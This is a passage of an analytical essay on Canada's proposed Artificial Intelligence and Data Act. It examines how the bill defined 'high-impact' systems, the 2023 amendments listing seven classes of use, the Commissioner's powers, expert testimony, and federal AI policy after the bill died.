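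Kim and Thomasen wanted the whole exclusion removed, and pointed to the federal police's use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that privacy commissioners found had broken privacy law. The Minister replied that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already holds government to stricter standards, that the Directive applies to departments, and that AIDA would still cover private companies selling high-impact systems to police or courts. This reply is fair about suppliers but weaker on how departments use the systems they buy, because the Directive is a policy that the government can change without Parliament.

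### No complaint and no right to sue

Even if AIDA had defined "high-impact system" perfectly, it would not have let a rejected job applicant file a complaint or sue for a breach. She could have written to the Minister, but the bill did not require an investigation. A firm might have paid a large penalty for harming her, but AIDA would not have directed any of the money to her. By contrast, another part of the same bill would have let people take privacy complaints to the Privacy Commissioner and then appeal to a new tribunal, as Charland and colleagues explain.

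Scassa attributes AIDA's lack of individually enforceable rights to risk regulation, which aims to prevent harm more than to compensate for it, and notes that the EU's 2021 draft also lacked them. The act the EU adopted in 2024 does let people complain to a national authority. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who wanted AIDA to pass, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that accountability under the bill depended on "state action only". She suggested considering private rights of action.

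AIDA's defenders could reply that people can already sue for negligence or breach of contract, and that human rights law and privacy law can both provide compensation. Scassa accepts this but doubts that these remedies suit AI, because a claimant would have to untangle a complex system, get past the company's trade secrets and pay for it all. Scassa cites class actions over data breaches that failed because the victims could not prove a loss or its cause. Those cases are a reasonable warning, but they are about stolen data, and Scassa says only that it "remains to be seen" how well existing remedies will work for AI.

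A right to complain would also have been of little use to people who did not know that software had ranked them. The public descriptions under clause 11 might have told them, but only about high-impact systems. Another part of Bill C-27 would have given people an explanation of an automated decision on request, but they would have had to know to ask. The high-impact threshold therefore affected people's chances of redress as well as the prevention of harm.

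### Dropping the threshold

Kim and Thomasen's most radical proposal was to remove "high-impact" from clauses 8, 9, 11 and 12, so that the duties to mitigate risks, monitor the mitigation measures, publish a description of the system and report harm would apply to every AI system the act covered. They argue that a threshold rewards firms for describing their products as unimportant, and that many harms arise in settings the developer never expected. If the cabinet defined "high-impact" broadly enough to cover those harms, they say, the category would serve little purpose. Thomasen repeated the objection in committee testimony, published on openparliament.ca, saying that a single high threshold "undermines any regulatory flexibility".

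AIDA's definition of an AI system covered a lot of everyday software, so Kim and Thomasen would have let the regulations set lighter duties for simple or low-risk systems. Their approach would have protected more people, since a hiring firm could not have avoided testing its software by deciding that it was not high-impact.

Kim and Thomasen's proposal to drop the "high-impact" label would have left more for the cabinet to decide, which was the concern in Scassa's blank-cheque argument. The hiring firm would have known that the act applied to it, but not whether it had to complete a one-page checklist or a full audit. Their list of changes also left out clause 17, so the Minister's power to halt a dangerous system would still have depended on the label.

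## The 2023 list of high-impact uses and what came after

By the autumn of 2023 the government no longer planned to leave "high-impact system" undefined. François-Philippe Champagne, then the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, told the House industry committee on 26 September that he would amend AIDA, but he did not provide the wording. According to Torkin Manes' *Legislative Update* (2023), a law firm's note, the committee passed a motion asking for the changes in writing, and on 3 October he sent a letter outlining them. A second letter, on 28 November, contained the text of the AIDA amendments and came with a guide to the changes from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Champagne wrote that the most consistent request since the bill was tabled had been for "more clarity".

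### Seven classes of use

The November text would have made a system high-impact if one or more of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" a class listed in a schedule. A schedule is a list at the end of a statute, so members of Parliament would have voted on it with the rest of the bill. This one had seven classes:

| Class | Uses of AI it covered |
|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Decisions about recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination |
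| 2. Services | Deciding whether a person gets a service, what type, at what cost, or with what priority |
| 3. Biometrics | Identifying people from biometric information, except to confirm their identity with their consent; assessing behaviour or state of mind |
| 4. Online content | Moderating or ranking content on search engines, social media and other online platforms |
| 5. Health care and emergency services | Any matter relating to either, except uses that count as medical devices for humans |
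| 6. Courts and tribunals | Making a determination about an individual who is a party to a case |
| 7. Policing | Helping peace officers exercise their powers and carry out their duties |

The first class would cover the Ontario firm's software, which ranks job applicants. The department's guide gives "how to rank applicants" as an example of an employment decision. If the firm had asked whether its software was high-impact, a lawyer could only have said "wait" in 2022 and "probably yes" in the spring of 2023, but could now have said "yes, if this passes". The firm couldn't have avoided the label by describing its product differently, because the test was what someone could reasonably conclude about the product's intended uses.

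Other cases were less clear. If an employer pasted résumés into a general chatbot and asked for the best five, the definition did not specify whether the chatbot maker's intention counted or the employer's. The amendments gave "general-purpose" systems such as chatbots their own duties, whether or not they were high-impact. The makers of these systems would have needed an outside assessor to check their compliance, but the employer would not.

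### What the cabinet could still change

A new clause 36.1 would have let the cabinet add, vary or delete a class by regulation. The cabinet would first have had to consider:

- the risk of adverse effects on individuals, the economy and society;
- how severe and widespread those effects were;
- the social and economic circumstances of the people affected;
- whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

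Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada compared this arrangement to the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act.

The new clause meets much of Scassa's "blank cheque" objection. The cabinet would have started from seven classes approved by Parliament, rather than from nothing as under the 2022 text, and the law would have required it to weigh these four factors. The similar factors in the Companion Document were not binding. But the cabinet could still have weighed all four and then deleted class 1, taking hiring software off the list without going back to Parliament. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had recommended a minimum list that the government could add to, which would have protected job applicants better.

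The amendments did much less about the other gaps that Scassa had found. The redrafted clause 10 set out eight requirements for the hiring firm to meet before it first put its software on the market, such as assessing adverse impacts, setting up measures to mitigate risks, testing those measures and preparing a manual. Six of the eight referred to regulations that the cabinet had yet to write, and a seventh, on any machine learning model inside the software, did so indirectly, through another clause. Only the duty to test the mitigation measures did not mention regulations, but the firm could not have tested those measures until it knew what the regulations required of them. Regulations would also have set the deadline for the firm if it was already selling its software.

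So the firm would have known that the law covered it, but not what it had to do. Its European competitor, which is still waiting for technical standards, is in roughly the same position.

### Harm and the Commissioner

The amendments kept the definition of harm but changed which harms a firm had to report. The 2022 text required notice to the Minister of actual or likely "material harm". The new text applied to "serious harm", and the department gave death and bodily harm as examples. It also required more of the system's operator. If the system had caused serious harm, or the safeguards against it were not working, the operator would have had to report to the Commissioner and shut the system down until better safeguards were in place.

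This is a strong rule for a system that injures people, but it may have weakened protection for the job applicants. A lost job could well have counted as "material" harm, but it is doubtful that it would have counted as "serious" harm if the standard were death and bodily harm.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner gained more. In the 2022 text this official had only the powers that the Minister chose to delegate. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged that people saw a conflict of interest between the Minister's enforcement role and the department's economic goals. The amendments would therefore have given the powers of investigation to the Commissioner directly. The Commissioner could have:

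- ordered the hiring firm to hand over its assessment of whether its software was high-impact, and then had to tell the firm, with reasons, whether that assessment was right;
- entered business premises, tested systems and carried out audits;
- refused a request from the Minister for an audit, and in fact would have had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one.

The Minister would have kept the power to order a firm to fix a breach or stop using a system. The Commissioner would still have been an official in the Minister's department. If the post were vacant, the Minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers, so a minister could have kept all of them by not filling it.

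A week after the November letter, Erica Ifill complained to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the Commissioner was not independent and that the Commissioner's powers depended on the Minister's discretion. She was right about independence. Her point about discretion applies more to the 2022 text than to the amendments, though it remained partly true because the Minister could choose whether to fill the post.

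### Scassa and the other reactions

Scassa testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 26 October 2023, between the two letters, so she had only an outline of the AIDA amendments. She spent her opening statement on the privacy part of Bill C-27, but mentioned "very substantial concerns" about AIDA and offered to discuss them. One of her privacy arguments closely resembles her argument about AIDA. The bill would have let organizations use certain publicly available personal information without consent, and left regulations to specify which information. Scassa objected that new regulations could easily change the rule and said it belonged in the statute.

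Michael Geist, who holds the University of Ottawa's research chair in internet law, complained at the same meeting that witnesses seemed forced to choose between privacy and AI. He said that announcing amendments while withholding their text "broke the hearings". He was also puzzled that the high-impact classes included search and social media algorithms. In OpenMedia's *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee*, civil society groups asked the committee to restart its AIDA hearings because many witnesses had already used their turn to testify.

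In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Brenda McPhail of McMaster University objected to relying on a single threshold. She said that the outlined amendments still left "high-impact" unclear, and that regulating only high-impact systems would not be enough however the government defined them. She preferred the Toronto Police Service's rules for its own AI, which sort systems into low, medium and high risk, plus a category too risky to use. Even a low-risk system must be assessed before it gets that label. If AIDA had worked this way, a firm whose system fell just below the top tier would still have had some duties.

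Outside Parliament, Scassa also told the news outlet The Logic that the bill's overall structure was still "baked into the legislation", and at a bar association symposium she spoke of "making law on the fly". The November text supports the first remark, since it kept the Minister's central role and the heavy reliance on regulations. The second is also fair, because the government was replacing the bill's main duties while the committee was already hearing witnesses.

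Some lawyers welcomed the list as clearer and closer to the EU's model. It was clearer for the hiring firm, but it resembled the EU's model only in part, because the EU's 2021 draft listed education as a separate field and the Canadian schedule did not mention it. A university place might have counted as a "service" under class 2, but the schedule left this unclear.

Sookman, who had attacked the 2022 text as vague, thought the new classes were also vague and not tied to any level of risk. For example, software that decides which caller a phone company answers first would apparently have been high-impact under Class 2 because it sets the priority of a service, and so would software that decides who gets a mortgage.

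The government answered that duties would "scale in proportion to the risks" and that a low-risk use would need little mitigation. This is a reasonable way to run a broad category, but the amendments contained few rules to bring it about. They would have let a firm fit its internal policies to its size and risks, and required the Commissioner to consider a firm's size. Otherwise the scaling would mostly have depended on regulations, so the phone company would have known it was covered, but not whether it had to do much until those regulations were made.

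Champagne urged the committee to pass AIDA quickly, warning that AI systems would otherwise stay unregulated in Canada for "many more years". The bill died before Parliament could adopt his amendments.

### Scassa's testimony in March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Scassa appeared again before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which was starting a new study of AI. She described AIDA as a set of ex ante duties that applied only to high-impact systems, with mostly "light-touch" oversight. She said that high-impact systems were "initially undefined" and that the Minister's amendments then "sketched out" categories that mainly concerned uses involving people, such as employment and biometrics.

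Scassa also objected that the list left out industrial and manufacturing systems, which can be dangerous. The November text supports her. The amendments widened the bill's definition of an AI system, which had covered only technology that processes data about human activities. A program controlling a chemical plant could then have counted as one, but none of the seven classes would have made it high-impact. The EU's 2021 draft did list safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Scassa acknowledged that the cabinet could have added classes later.

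Julien Billot, who runs Scale AI, a Montreal organization that funds industrial AI projects, testified the same day and saw less need for such rules. He said industrial AI mostly does things like "counting eggs" and improving maintenance, which he thought raised no regulatory issues. But his examples included planning the maintenance of aircraft engines, where a mistake could kill people. Aviation already has a safety regulator, so this may be an argument for giving that regulator the means to check AI rather than adding an eighth class.

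Scassa told the committee that the signals "now seem clear that AIDA will not be resurrected". She did not accept that this left Canada without AI regulation, although she cited a KPMG survey in which 92 percent of Canadians believed exactly that. Privacy law already applies to AI, and regulators, government departments and professional bodies have issued a good deal of guidance. The trouble is that these rules are scattered and often voluntary. She identified three gaps:

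1. Oversight is weak. Some compliance may have to become compulsory, and existing regulators may need new powers and more money.
2. The rules are hard to find, especially for small businesses. A national body could coordinate them, make them more visible and take up people's concerns about AI systems.
3. Reform is piecemeal, so the government should map out which laws need to change.

In 2023 Scassa wanted Canada to scrap AIDA and start again, but in 2026 she did not ask for a new general law. None of her 2026 recommendations requires anyone to define a "high-impact system". A similar problem could return on a smaller scale, because she said that compliance might need to be compulsory "in some contexts" and somebody would have to decide which ones.

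Ted Falk, a Conservative member, asked Scassa what had gone wrong with consultation on AIDA. She replied that the government had held no public consultation before tabling the bill, so its approach went unexplained until the Companion Document came out nine months later. She thought this led to misconceptions that made the bill very hard to move forward. The bill was also unprepared for generative AI, which reached the public five months after the bill was tabled. This supports the case for flexible rules, and the government could have used it to defend its approach. But flexibility alone would not have been enough, because the government decided it had to rewrite the bill to deal with general-purpose systems.

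### Federal AI law in late 2026

AIDA has no successor. On 4 June 2026 the government released a national AI strategy that focused on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI, Ha (2026) reported in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the strategy introduces no comprehensive AI law and confirms that the government is not considering one for now. Lawyers interviewed for Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expected the government to deal with AI through other laws instead.

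Two narrower bills arrived the same month. Bill C-34, on online safety, would give companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act "responsibly". It would require protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. AIDA's critics had the same worry about that act, but C-34 names chatbots, so their makers can at least know that it covers them. The other bill, C-36, would reform privacy law.

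The law firm Fasken, in *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), sees some benefit in the lack of a new law, because companies can design their AI governance around what they do. Stevenson and da Mota, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argue in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that Canada should put coordinating its existing rules ahead of writing new ones, which is close to Scassa's second recommendation.

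A Senate committee that studied AI from February to May 2026 was less comfortable with the current situation. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists algorithmic discrimination and the lack of meaningful accountability mechanisms among the committee's concerns.

The government also consulted on AI transparency over the summer. In his submission, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) proposed a law that would make AI companies disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data and government demands for user data. He also said Bill C-36 was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. If he is right, an applicant rejected by the Ontario firm's software will still be waiting for that transparency eight years after the government tabled AIDA.
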